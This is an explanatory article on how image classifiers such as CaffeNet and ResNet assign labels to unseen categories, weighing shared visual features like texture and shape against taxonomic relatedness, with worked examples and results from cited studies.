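# How image classifiers assign unseen categories: shared visual features and taxonomy

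## What a classifier does with an object it has no category for

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list of categories. People label a large collection of images, and training adjusts the program's internal numbers until its labels mostly agree with theirs. Much of the research uses ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 categories and 1,281,167 training images, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for ImageNet*. The ImageNet list includes zebras and daisies but not giraffes or roses. When a classifier is given a picture of an object from an unseen category, one without labelled examples in its training data, it still returns one of its listed labels. The choice might depend on visible features, such as colour, surface pattern or outline, that the object shares with a listed category. It might also depend on how close the object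 is to a listed category in a taxonomy, a tree in which jaguars and leopards are both cats, cats are mammals and mammals are animals.

In a well-known informal test, Khurshudov (2015, *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*) gave CaffeNet, a freely available network trained on ImageNet, a photograph of a sofa with leopard-print upholstery. The network classified it as a jaguar, which is class 290 on the ImageNet list; leopard is class 288. The list also includes "studio couch, day bed" (class 831), so sofas were very nearly a seen category, and this one was unusual for its fabric.

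Khurshudov's explanation starts with the differences between the cats' coats. A jaguar has large rosettes with a small spot inside, a leopard has smaller rosettes, and a cheetah has plain spots. These markings help a network tell the three apart much more than jaw size does. They are also visible from almost any angle, whereas a cat's outline changes with every pose. Spotted sofas are so rare in photographs that training hardly ever penalises the network for relying on spots.

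He called this a guess, and one picture cannot confirm it. The case shows that a network can label a piece of furniture as a cat, far from its place in any sensible taxonomy, even when a furniture label is available, but it gives no error rate. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the spots, because Khurshudov reported no test of the same sofa in plain grey cloth, or of the cloth without the sofa. CaffeNet is also a small network by present standards. Even in 2015, the result did not hold for every classifier. Khurshudov got a wrong answer from Wolfram's ImageIdentify service only after rotating the picture by 90 degrees, and two readers in a Hacker News thread about the post (anglerfish, 2015) reported that the service named the upright sofa correctly.

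### From image to label

CaffeNet works on the same principle as AlexNet, which *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* introduced. AlexNet has 60 million adjustable numbers in five convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and ends in a 1,000-way "softmax". An image enters as a grid of numbers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid, and each filter gives a high value wherever the patch beneath it matches the filter's pattern. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. Just before the output, the network has reduced the whole image to a list of numbers z, with one entry z_j for each feature j.

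In the simplest case, z_j is positive when some pattern is present in the image and zero when it is absent. But Dietterich and Guyer (2022) note in *The Familiarity Hypothesis* that a single feature can respond to a complicated combination of patterns, and that some features become more active when a pattern is missing. Features also don't come with names such as "spots".

The network then computes a raw score, or logit, for every category k. Each category has its own list of weights w_k, and the logit is the weighted sum of the features:

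s_k = w_k·z = w_k1 z_1 + w_k2 z_2 + …

(Most networks also add a constant for each category, which makes no difference to the argument.) A feature with a positive weight counts in favour of the category and one with a negative weight counts against it. The softmax function finally turns the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K))

where K is the number of categories. The category with the highest probability becomes the label. It is always the category with the highest logit, because the exponential function preserves order.

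Training sets both the filters and the weights. The usual loss function, cross-entropy, is −log p for each training image, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct category. Because the loss depends only on p, it ignores any relation between categories, as Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Making Better Mistakes*. If the network gives "jaguar" a probability of 0.2 on a picture of a jaguar, the penalty is the same whether the other 0.8 went to "leopard" or to "studio couch".

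### The sofa in numbers

A hypothetical network with four features and three categories (jaguar, armchair and brown bear) is enough to reproduce the sofa error. Sofa is an unseen category for this network. The leopard-print sofa activates the spot feature strongly, the cushion feature somewhat less, and the leg and fur features a little. The fur feature activates because the fabric is plush.

| Feature | Activation z for the sofa | Jaguar weight | Armchair weight | Brown bear weight |
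|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 3 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Fur | 1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Cushions | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Logit** | | **6** | **4** | **−1** |

The jaguar's logit is 3×2 + 1×1 + 2×(−1) + 1×1 = 6. Softmax turns the three logits into 88.0% for jaguar, 11.9% for armchair and 0.1% for brown bear. The legs don't affect these percentages because they add 1 to every logit, and softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

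If only the jaguar's weight for spots changes, from 2 to 1, the jaguar's logit drops to 3 and the other two stay the same. Training might produce this change if the data contained plenty of spotted furniture. The probabilities become 26.8%, 72.7% and 0.5%, so the classifier now labels the sofa an armchair.

The network labeled the sofa an armchair because both have cushions, and the spots no longer outweighed that shared feature. No entry in the table stands for furniture, and neither calculation uses the tree of categories. A network can therefore give an answer that agrees with the taxonomy without containing one, so a sensible label alone doesn't show that the network understands furniture.

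### No output for "none of these"

The probabilities of the listed categories always add up to one, so the network divides all of its confidence among them, whatever the picture shows. *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* (2018) traces the closed character of deep networks to this normalisation. Unfamiliar objects often receive an uneven spread of probabilities, which does more harm than an even spread of low ones would. Suppose the invented network receives an image with one faint patch of spots and nothing else, so that z is 1 for spots and 0 for the rest. The logits are 2, 0 and −1, and the network assigns jaguar a probability of 84%. The evidence for a jaguar is very weak, but the probability is high because softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, and the evidence for the other two categories is even weaker.

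*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) reports that an ImageNet network labelled a picture of rocks a baseball and a fish from outside its list of categories a hammerhead shark. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) still describes deep networks as ordinarily mapping unknown classes onto known ones with confidence. Adding an "other" category only partly solves the problem because, as Bendale and Boult observe, nobody can collect training examples of everything that might turn up.

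### Three possible outcomes

How a classifier treats an unseen object therefore depends on what its designers have added to the plain network. If they have added nothing, the classifier assigns the object a known label, as it did with the sofa.

A classifier can instead be given a rule for rejecting doubtful cases and flagging the object as unknown, an approach called open-set recognition. In the simplest version, the system answers "unknown" when its best score falls below a threshold. *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014) extends this into a cycle in which the system collects the unknowns, people label them, and the system learns the new categories without retraining from scratch.

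Logits separate these images more clearly than softmax probabilities do. A real jaguar might give the invented network activations of 4 for spots, 3 for fur, 0 for cushions and 1 for legs, which produce a jaguar logit of 12. The sofa reached only 6 and the faint patch of spots only 2, but the softmax probabilities of 99.8%, 88% and 84% largely hide this difference. Dietterich and Guyer propose that detectors of new categories succeed mainly by registering an absence of familiar features, which the low logits reflect here. If so, they should fail on close lookalikes, a weakness that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls the "familiarity trap".

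The last possibility is zero-shot classification, in which the system names the object with the help of side information, such as a list of attributes or a text. Suppose a description of sofas mentions cushions and legs but not spots or fur, and a designer turns it into a fourth set of weights: 0 for spots, 0 for fur, 3 for cushions and 1 for legs. The sofa's logit for the new category is 7, which is higher than the jaguar's 6, so the network names a kind of object for which it has never had a labelled picture. Some methods take the side information from a taxonomy instead. Brust and Denzler (2018) stress in *Not just a matter of semantics* that these methods can work only to the extent that the taxonomy predicts what things look like.

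### Resemblance

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines texture as an image region with spatially stationary statistics, meaning that samples from anywhere in the region have about the same mix of light, dark and colour. Leopard fur fits this definition, as does a picture crammed with bottles, but a single bottle does not. The paper defines shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, including those inside its silhouette. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) divides shape into global shape, the outline of the whole object, and local shape, the form of its parts, and treats colour as a separate feature. The distinction between texture and local shape depends on scale, since each rosette on a jaguar has a small shape of its own.

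Visual similarity is how alike two images or categories look, and it has no agreed measure. Brust and Denzler compared five measures on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Two measured differences between pixels, one measured structural similarity, one compared summaries of the whole scene, and one counted how often trained networks confused two categories. On average, the five rankings of category pairs correlated at only 0.17. Five measures of closeness in a taxonomy, applied to the same categories, correlated at 0.89, though all five used the same tree. A claim that a network relies on visual similarity is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

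### Relatedness

Two taxonomies dominate this research. WordNet is a database of English words that arranges nouns in a hierarchy of "is a" relations. For example, a sofa is a seat, and a seat is a piece of furniture. ImageNet's categories come from WordNet. The biological taxonomy groups organisms by descent into species, genera and families, and Bertinetto and colleagues use it for iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. The same animals can be grouped differently in the two taxonomies. WordNet sorts dogs partly by their work, such as hunting dogs or working dogs, while the biological taxonomy puts every breed in one species.

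Taxonomic distance is the number of steps up the tree from a category to the lowest ancestor that it shares with another. Shi, Gare and colleagues (2024), in *LCA-on-the-Line*, write the general form as

D(y′, y) = f(y) − f(a)

where y is the true category, y′ the predicted one and a their lowest common ancestor. If f is depth in the tree, D counts steps. An ostrich and a crane meet at "bird", while an ostrich and a lion meet only higher up, at "vertebrate", so a network that takes an ostrich for a crane has made the smaller error. The count can change with the end one starts from, because some branches have more levels than others. A step also means more in some places than in others, and for this reason Shi and colleagues replace depth with information content, a measure of how specific a category is.

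A taxonomy captures only some of the ways things are related in meaning. It leaves out, for example, that people use hammers with nails and that deer live in forests. Brust and Denzler use "semantic similarity" for closeness in the taxonomy and "semantic relatedness" for links of any kind. The distinction matters for photographs because related things often appear against the same background. In their data, the pairs that looked far more alike than WordNet would suggest all matched an animal with "forest". *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (2015) reports that a soccer ball and a football helmet are also visually close but distant in WordNet. It measured visual closeness from a network's outputs, which could reflect the objects' round outlines or the grass and players around them.

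### Pairs that separate looks from kinship

For most pairs of categories, the influence of shared visual features can't be separated from that of taxonomy. According to a definition reproduced by the terminology service Loterre under *taxonomic relation*, taxonomically related concepts typically share features of colour and shape. If a network labels an unfamiliar wolf a husky, for example, the label is consistent with both influences.

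Dolphins and sharks make a better test. A dolphin shares a shark's general outline, grey skin and watery background, but it is a mammal, and its nearest living relatives outside the whales are hippopotamuses. A network whose list held sharks and hippopotamuses but no whales would have to classify a dolphin either by resemblance, as a shark, or by descent, as a hippopotamus. ImageNet's own list doesn't allow this test, because it includes the killer whale, which is a dolphin and looks like one. Bendale and Boult give a hint of what to expect. In their illustrations, a picture of a shark raises the scores of other sharks, whales and large fish, but not those of dogs or baseballs. They attribute this to visual features shared by the animals and their surroundings, but they describe only a few activation patterns and did not measure the effect.

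Zebras and horses belong to the same genus and have nearly the same outline, but their coats differ. Suppose that a network without a zebra category calls a zebra a horse and not, say, a tiger. That result counts against texture as the deciding feature, and leaves open whether the outline or the kinship did the work. (On ImageNet one would have to run the test the other way round, since zebras are on the list and horses appear only as "sorrel", a reddish-brown horse.)

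A lizard that mimics a leaf is a better test of whether a classifier follows visual features or taxonomy. Some geckos have the colour, veins and ragged edge of a dead leaf, so they look like leaves in texture, colour and shape, and only the taxonomy groups them with other reptiles. ImageNet has eleven kinds of lizard but no leaf, so this test also needs a different list of categories. Brust and Denzler give an example of the opposite case, the orchid and the sunflower, which look little alike but are close in WordNet because both are flowers.

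### Two accounts and their predictions

On the feature account, a classifier assigns an unseen object to the category that gives the most weight to the features the object activates, wherever that category sits in the taxonomy. Changing the object's surface or outline should therefore change its label, even though its place in the taxonomy stays the same. The classifier should also choose an unrelated category that looks like the object more often than a related one that looks different. Once researchers hold visual similarity constant, taxonomic distance should not help predict the label.

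A plain classifier works only from pixels and never receives the taxonomic tree, so the taxonomy account can be read as a claim about learned features. On this reading, training produces features that respond to a whole branch, such as birds or animals in general, even when its members have little surface or outline in common. A new member of the branch would then tend to get a label from inside it. The account predicts that labels stay within the branch when the object's appearance changes, that the classifier picks the closer relative when two candidates look equally similar, and that mistakes cluster by branch more tightly than resemblance can explain.

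Designers can also deliberately build the taxonomy into training. Bertinetto and colleagues trained networks on "soft labels", which give most of the weight to the correct category and some to the others, in shares that shrink exponentially with taxonomic distance. The target for a picture of a jaguar might be 90% jaguar, 9% brown bear and 1% armchair. If such a network assigns unseen animals to animal labels, that is no evidence that ordinary training produces the same effect, because the taxonomy was built into its targets.

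Near misses alone are not enough to decide between the accounts. Shi and colleagues suggest that a network which recognises ostriches by their long legs and necks will mistake them for flamingos or cranes, while one that relies on the grass in the background may label them as lions. The first network's mistake is taxonomically better, but it comes entirely from visible features.

The same caution applies to shape. The "texture hypothesis" and the "shape hypothesis" that Geirhos and colleagues compare both concern visible cues. If their networks had labelled a cat-shaped image with an elephant's skin "cat", as people did, they would have been relying on outline over texture, and kinship would still have played no part. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mostly on local shape, which revises the feature account but still explains the labels by visible features. Evidence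 for the taxonomy account has to come from comparisons that hold shape, colour and background equal as well as texture.

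## How closely visual resemblance follows taxonomy

A classifier's labels can agree with a taxonomy it was never given, because related things often share visible features. For example, a network that learns to respond to feathers will tend to treat birds alike. The amount of agreement depends on which shared features the network learns and how well the taxonomy predicts appearance.

### Why training finds broad branches first

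Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out exactly how a simple network acquires such groupings. The network takes the identity of an item, such as a canary, and outputs a list of the item's properties, such as "can fly". It is a deep linear network with one hidden layer, which means it only multiplies the input by two sets of weights in turn, with no thresholds or other nonlinear steps.

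The training data form a table with a column for each item and a row for each property. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, breaks any such table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a contrast between items, such as animals versus plants, with the properties that distinguish them, such as moving versus having roots. A pattern's singular value, s, measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for.

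The network learns each pattern separately. If a is the strength it has learned so far, then

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ sets the pace of training. The weights start out small and random, so a starts near zero. Growth is slow then, because both layers have to carry the pattern and neither does so yet. The time to learn a pattern is roughly

t ≈ (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where ε is the small starting strength. Doubling s therefore cuts the time nearly in half. In a network without a hidden layer, all patterns take about the same time.

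Saxe and colleagues modelled properties that pass down an evolutionary tree, with a small chance of changing at each branch. Items with a recent common ancestor then share more properties, and the broadest splits have the largest singular values, so the network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. In other trees, where neighbouring categories have opposite properties, the network can learn an intermediate level, such as "bird", before a broader one.

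### Hooves and stripes

Four animals are enough to show the calculation. Zebras and horses belong to one branch of the taxonomy, and tigers and lions belong to another. The last two rows describe coat features shared across branches, and the first calculation leaves them out.

| Property | Zebra | Horse | Tiger | Lion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four legs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hooves | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
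| Long muzzle | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claws | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Short muzzle | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Upright mane | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forelock | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Orange coat | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mane around the face | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *Stripes* | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *Plain coat* | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a table this regular, counting gives the strength of a grouping. For any animal, s² is the total number of properties it shares with each member of its own group (itself included), minus the same total for the other group.

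Without the coat rows, the zebra has four properties and shares three of them with the horse and one each with the tiger and the lion. The branch contrast has s² = (4 + 3) − (1 + 1) = 5, so s is 2.24. The contrast between zebra and horse has s² = 4 − 3 = 1. If we ignore the logarithm, the network takes a little over twice as long to tell a zebra from a horse as to tell hoofed animals from cats.

With the coat rows included, the zebra has five properties and shares three of them with the horse, two with the tiger and one with the lion. The branch contrast is still (5 + 3) − (2 + 1) = 5. The coat rows add a second grouping, zebra and tiger against horse and lion, with s² = (5 + 2) − (3 + 1) = 3. This stripe grouping comes after the branch and before the remaining differences between single animals.

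The network can also learn the coat grouping before the branch. Two pairs of rows support the branch (hooves against claws, long muzzle against short) and only one pair supports the coat grouping. If three pairs followed the coat, its s² would be 7 and the network would learn it first. A single pair is also enough if its entries are large. With entries of 2 instead of 1, the coat grouping has s² = 9, and it ties with the branch when the entries are √2, about 1.4. Photographs may well favour the coat in this way, since stripes cover most of the animal and show from nearly every side, while grass often hides the hooves.

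Saxe and colleagues give a similar example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. When they add one property that only the canary and the rose have, such as a bright colour, the finer groupings change and the salmon is grouped with the oak, even though its own properties are the same as before. The groupings depend on the whole table of items and properties, so adding or removing training categories can change how a network groups the others.

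With enough training time and hidden units, the network learns every pattern. If training stops early or the hidden layer is too narrow, it learns only the strongest patterns, and whether it groups a zebra with horses or with tigers depends on which patterns those are.

Saxe and colleagues also apply the theory to new items. They add an item known to have one familiar property, train only that item's connections to the hidden layer, and calculate which other properties the network will assign to it. With the full table above and entries of 1, a new animal known only to have hooves gets a score of 1 for a long muzzle, −0.19 for a short one, and 0.40 each for stripes and a plain coat. A new animal known only to have stripes gets 0.34 for both hooves and claws. The network in effect places the hoofed animal in a branch, although its only information about branches comes from the properties that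 the four known animals share.

### What the linear model leaves out

A linear network adds up separate contributions, so it can't treat stripes as evidence only when hooves are also present. Image classifiers can do this because they have nonlinear steps. The exact solutions also assume slow training from small random weights, so they don't describe a network that starts with substantial knowledge. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* still treats linear networks as a workable model of how depth affects learning, but it is also limited to linear mappings.

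The more serious gap between the theory and image classifiers is that the theory's network receives an item's identity and returns its properties, while an image classifier receives a picture, which shows the properties, and returns an identity. The classifier's target labels are unrelated to each other, because the cross-entropy loss treats every wrong label alike. If the inputs were also unrelated, as the theory assumes, every pattern would be equally strong and no branch would be learned before the others. Any preference for branches in an ordinary image classifier must therefore come from resemblances among the pictures.

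Saxe and colleagues offer some evidence that the result extends beyond linear networks. They compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, which also separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. But that network, like theirs, predicted properties from items rather than from photographs. Whether categories separate in the same order when the inputs are photographs depends on how closely the resemblance among the photographs follows the taxonomic tree.

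### How well WordNet predicts looks

Brust and Denzler measured how closely visual resemblance follows taxonomy in CIFAR-100. They compared all 10,000 pairings of its 100 categories, including each category with itself, and averaged their five visual measures into one score and their five WordNet measures into another. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.23. It disappeared when they shuffled the categories' places in WordNet, so the tree does carry some information about visual resemblance, but the correlation corresponds to only about 5% of the variation in rank.

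A baseline that assumes only that "different classes look different" correlated with visual similarity at 0.17, compared with 0.23 for WordNet. It gives a pair a 1 if both members are the same category and a 0 otherwise. The difference between the two correlations does not measure how much WordNet adds, because the figures are not parts of one total. Only 100 of the 10,000 pairs match a category with itself, so about 0.17 is the highest correlation the baseline could reach (assuming no ties), even if those pairs were the 100 most visually similar. If they top both the visual and WordNet rankings, they account for only about 0.03 of the 0.23. Most of the correlation between visual similarity and WordNet, weak as it is, comes from pairs of different categories.

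Mistakes followed the WordNet tree more closely. How often five trained networks confused two categories correlated at 0.39 with WordNet similarity, against 0.21 for the baseline, and at only 0.21 with the average of the four visual measures that did not come from the trained networks. This appears to favour the taxonomy account, since WordNet similarity predicted the networks' confusions better than visual resemblance did. Brust and Denzler attribute the stronger link to the networks' capacity for abstraction.

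The visual measures are crude, however. Brust and Denzler note that shifting a picture by a single pixel can considerably change a measure that works pixel by pixel. Two photographs of horses facing opposite ways can differ greatly on such a measure even though both show hooves, a muzzle and a mane. WordNet may predict confusions simply because categories close together in it tend to share parts that pixel comparisons miss.

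Deselaers and Ferrari (2011), in *Visual and Semantic Similarity in ImageNet*, reported a clearer relationship. They used a much larger early version of ImageNet, with 9,353,897 images in 14,791 categories. To describe each image they used GIST, which records the strength of edges in different directions across a 4×4 grid. For taxonomic distance they used the Jiang–Conrath measure,

D(S, T) = 2 log p(a) − log p(S) − log p(T)

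where p is the share of all images that belong to a category and a is the most specific ancestor that S and T have in common. Carnivores are 3.87 from primates on this scale and 9.04 from fish. Average visual distance rose steadily with taxonomic distance, and colour histograms and another standard image descriptor gave similar curves.

The curves are compatible with the weak correlation Brust and Denzler found. Deselaers and Ferrari sorted the pairs into 100 bands of taxonomic distance and plotted the average for each band. These averages can rise smoothly from band to band even when individual pairs vary widely.

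They also repeated the measurement on objects cropped out of their backgrounds, using the 548 categories in which the objects' positions were marked. At short taxonomic distances, visual distance rose faster for the crops than for whole photographs, because related animals such as dogs and horses often appear in similar places. Beyond a taxonomic distance of about 20, visual distance levelled off for the crops but kept rising for whole photographs, because animals and manufactured objects appear in very different surroundings. For the objects themselves, the tree predicts resemblance among fairly close relatives but is almost no help in predicting which of two remote categories will look more similar to a given one.

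How closely visual resemblance follows taxonomy also depends on the kind of category. Deselaers and Ferrari picked the most typical image in each category and checked how well it represented the category's other images. It did best for specific natural categories, such as rift valleys and the Atlantic manta, and worst for manufactured things defined by their function, such as grates.

In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) studied classification itself rather than resemblance, at a scale no one had tried before. An ImageNet presentation of the work (2010) lists "Hierarchy matters" among its lessons. Deng, Berg and Fei-Fei (2011) likewise concluded that recognition now involved enough categories for hierarchical relationships to affect performance.

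A longer list of category labels also contains more close relatives, so confusions within a branch of the taxonomy become more common by chance alone. *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"* (Mopuri, Shaj and Babu, 2020) counts 117 dog breeds in the standard ImageNet list of 1,000. A classifier that picked a wrong label at random for a picture of a dog would choose another breed about 12% of the time.

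### Resemblance inside the classifier

Mopuri and colleagues measured visual similarity from the classifier's own weights, as the cosine of the angle between the weight lists of two categories:

Vis(i, j) = w_i·w_j / (|w_i| |w_j|)

The visual similarity between two categories is high when the same features count for and against both. Four ImageNet networks, from CaffeNet to the much deeper ResNet-152, produced closely matching similarity values.

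In GoogLeNet, another of the four networks, 95% of pairs scored below 0.1, but brain coral and jackfruit, which both have a knobbly, rounded surface, scored 0.23. Their WordNet similarity was 0.46 on a scale that runs up to 1, close to the median of 0.4 for ImageNet pairs. Mopuri and colleagues describe such cases as uncommon, and found that a network's top few labels for a picture are usually similar in both appearance and meaning.

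The same formula gives 0.33 for jaguar and brown bear and −0.31 for jaguar and armchair in the invented network that called a leopard-print sofa a jaguar. The network's weights group the two mammals and separate them from the furniture, as a taxonomy would. It still labelled the sofa a jaguar because the label depends on the features in the particular picture. We therefore cannot tell which label an unusual object will get from how well a network's categories match a taxonomy.

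### Lowest common ancestors and accuracy

Shi and colleagues score a mistake by its lowest-common-ancestor (LCA) distance, f(y) − f(a), where y is the true category and a is the lowest ancestor it shares with the predicted category. A simple choice for f is information content, the negative base-2 logarithm of the share of listed categories that fall under a node. Suppose a list has 1,000 categories, of which 400 are vertebrates and 50 of those are birds. "Ostrich" has an information content of log₂(1000) = 9.97, "bird" has log₂(1000/50) = 4.32, and "vertebrate" has log₂(1000/400) = 1.32. Mistaking an ostrich for a crane gives a distance of 9.97 − 4.32, or about 5.6, and mistaking it for a lion gives about 8.6. A model's score is the average distance over the images it gets wrong.

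Shi and colleagues calculated this score on ordinary ImageNet pictures for 75 models, 36 trained on ImageNet labels and 39 vision-language models, which learn from images together with text. They compared the scores with the models' accuracy on five other test sets. ImageNet-v2 repeats the original collection procedure. The other four differ more from ImageNet and contain sketches, artistic renditions, photographs chosen because a standard network misclassifies them, and objects in unusual positions. The table gives R², the share of the variation in accuracy across models that a straight-line fit to the scores accounts for.

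| Test set | R² from ImageNet accuracy | R² from ImageNet LCA distance |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | 0.962 | 0.339 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.075 | 0.816 |
| ImageNet-R (renditions) | 0.020 | 0.779 |
| ImageNet-A (difficult photographs) | 0.009 | 0.704 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions) | 0.273 | 0.915 |

Models whose mistakes were closer to the correct class in the taxonomy did better on the four unfamiliar sets. ResNet50, trained on ImageNet labels, correctly classified 73.3% of ImageNet pictures and 31.6% of ObjectNet's, with an average lowest common ancestor (LCA) distance of 6.54. One version of CLIP, a vision-language model, correctly classified only 57.9% of ImageNet pictures but 39.8% of ObjectNet's, with an average LCA distance of 6.33.

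The 75 models come from two families that differ in training data, training method and the use of text. Within either family, ImageNet accuracy predicts accuracy on most of the other sets well, and the relation fails only when the families are mixed. Much of the advantage of LCA distance therefore comes from how it ranks one family against the other. Any of the differences between the families could affect both the mistakes their models make and their accuracy, so the results don't establish that the better models use something like the taxonomy.

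Shi and colleagues attribute the correlation to visible features. In their example, a model that has learned an ostrich's long legs and neck will also recognise the bird in a drawing, while a model that relies on grass will not. The learned features cause both the better accuracy and the mistakes that are closer in the taxonomy, which is only used to score the mistakes.

They also replaced WordNet with trees built from image features. For each of the 75 models, they built a tree by sorting the categories into ever smaller clusters according to how the model represented them. The average correlation (Pearson's r, ignoring the sign) between LCA distance and accuracy was 0.93 on ObjectNet, against 0.96 for WordNet, and 0.77 on sketches, against 0.90. Distances in trees built from images thus also correlate strongly with accuracy, though less strongly than WordNet distances. On sketches, renditions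 and difficult photographs, WordNet did better than even the best of the 75 alternatives, so taxonomy may explain something that visual resemblance does not. The gap could also mean that the clustering summarized resemblance poorly, because it forced the categories into a fixed number of groups at each level.

In a further experiment, the last layer of several networks was retrained with targets that reflected distance in WordNet. ResNet50's accuracy on renditions rose from 36.5% to 42.5%, while its accuracy on ImageNet itself barely changed. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the new version also averaged the weights from two training runs and the baseline did not, so the result suggests at most that a taxonomy can help when designers supply one.

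### Controlling for resemblance

To separate the accounts, a test needs categories that look alike but are distantly related, such as dolphins and sharks, or that are closely related but look different, such as dolphins and hippopotamuses. With a correlation as low as 0.23, suitable pairs should not be hard to find. Unless it also controls for visual resemblance, a test can't separate the accounts by counting how many mistakes stay within a branch, grading unknown objects by taxonomic steps, or finding a unit inside a network that responds to all birds.

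That control is difficult because each way of measuring resemblance has its own bias. Pixel measures miss shared parts, so in a test that relies on them, effects of visible features will look like effects of the taxonomy. Measures taken from the classifier's own weights or confusions already include any taxonomy the network has learned, so controlling for them would remove the effect being tested. Human ratings have a similar problem because people may not separate appearance from meaning, which is why Brust and Denzler avoided measures modelled on human judgement.

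Altering a picture avoids the need to measure visual resemblance. If an experimenter adds stripes to a photo of a horse and changes nothing else, any change in the label must come from the stripes.

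## Tests with images whose texture and shape disagree

Geirhos and colleagues tested networks and people on a large set of cue-conflict images, each combining the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. A leopard-print sofa is a real-life example. The label chosen for each image indicates which cue had more influence. Networks mostly followed texture, while people mostly followed shape. Later studies that changed the images, the scoring or both have disputed the finding about networks.

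### Making and scoring the images

Each image starts from two pictures, one for the shape and one for the texture. A technique called style transfer merges them, using the features of a convolutional network that already classifies photographs. From the shape picture it takes the strength of each feature at each position. From the texture picture it takes only how strongly each pair of features, i and j, occurs together:

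G_ij = Σ_p F_i(p) F_j(p)

where F_i(p) is the strength of feature i at position p and the sum runs over all positions. For elephant skin, the sum records that grey and wrinkles go together but not where in the picture they were. The program then adjusts the pixels of a new image until its features roughly match the shape picture's position by position, and its sums roughly match the texture picture's.

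*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection covers 16 broad categories, such as bear, clock and keyboard. Its 160 shape pictures and 48 texture pictures allow 7,680 combinations, of which 1,280 became test images.

An answer counts as a shape answer if it names the category that supplied the shape, and as a texture answer if it names the one that supplied the texture. The score is

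shape bias = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

and the texture bias is 1 minus this. Suppose a network sees 100 images and gives 15 shape answers, 45 texture answers and 40 answers that match neither. Its shape bias is 15/60, or 0.25, and the 40 other answers have no effect.

People chose the shape about 95% of the time, while standard networks such as ResNet-50 chose the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to the summary of results in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025). The networks' preference for texture depends partly on training, and networks trained on images whose textures no longer predict the category score much higher for shape.

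### Weaknesses of the images and the formula

The texture in these images can include other features of the object it came from, as in Burgert and colleagues' example of a boat with the "texture" of a chair, which keeps some of the chair's colour and contours. The texture also covers the background, so a network that adds up evidence across the whole picture receives more evidence of texture. The people in the original experiment answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have steered them towards shape.

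Kim and colleagues had 22 people name both the shape and the texture in the original images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. The strong human preference for shape may therefore be partly due to difficulty recognising the textures. Some shapes are also hard to recognise. In an image that combines a keyboard's shape with an elephant's texture, the keyboard is unrecognisable, so a network's answer of "elephant" is little evidence that it ignores visible shapes.

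Shape bias is a ratio, so it doesn't show how well a network recognises either shape or texture. In Kim and colleagues' example, a network that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape bias as one that gives 80% and 20%. Shape bias can also rise as a network gets worse. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of several networks with less and less numerical precision, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell while shape bias rose.

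The measured texture bias also depends on which answers are permitted. The test considers only a few preselected categories, so if a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", the test may record "cat". Kim and colleagues compared this method with allowing any ImageNet label, using the same pictures and the same range of convolutional networks. With all labels allowed, the first choice matched the shape in 4% of cases and the texture in 21%. With the restricted list, the figures were 20% and 30%. Putting these averages into the formula gives a texture bias of 0.84 with the full list and 0.60 with the restricted one.

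### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues instead weaken one cue in ordinary photographs and measure how much accuracy drops. They reason that when two cues disagree, a network may follow the more conspicuous one even if it doesn't depend on that cue in normal pictures.

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 in each of 16 categories. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid, whose pieces are about 37 pixels wide. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. Twenty people saw the pictures for a fifth of a second each and picked a category from a list of names, without icons, or answered "not clear". For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities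 of all the ImageNet labels within each category and counted an answer as correct only if the right category's total was above 0.5.

The table gives accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original pictures.

| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
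| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

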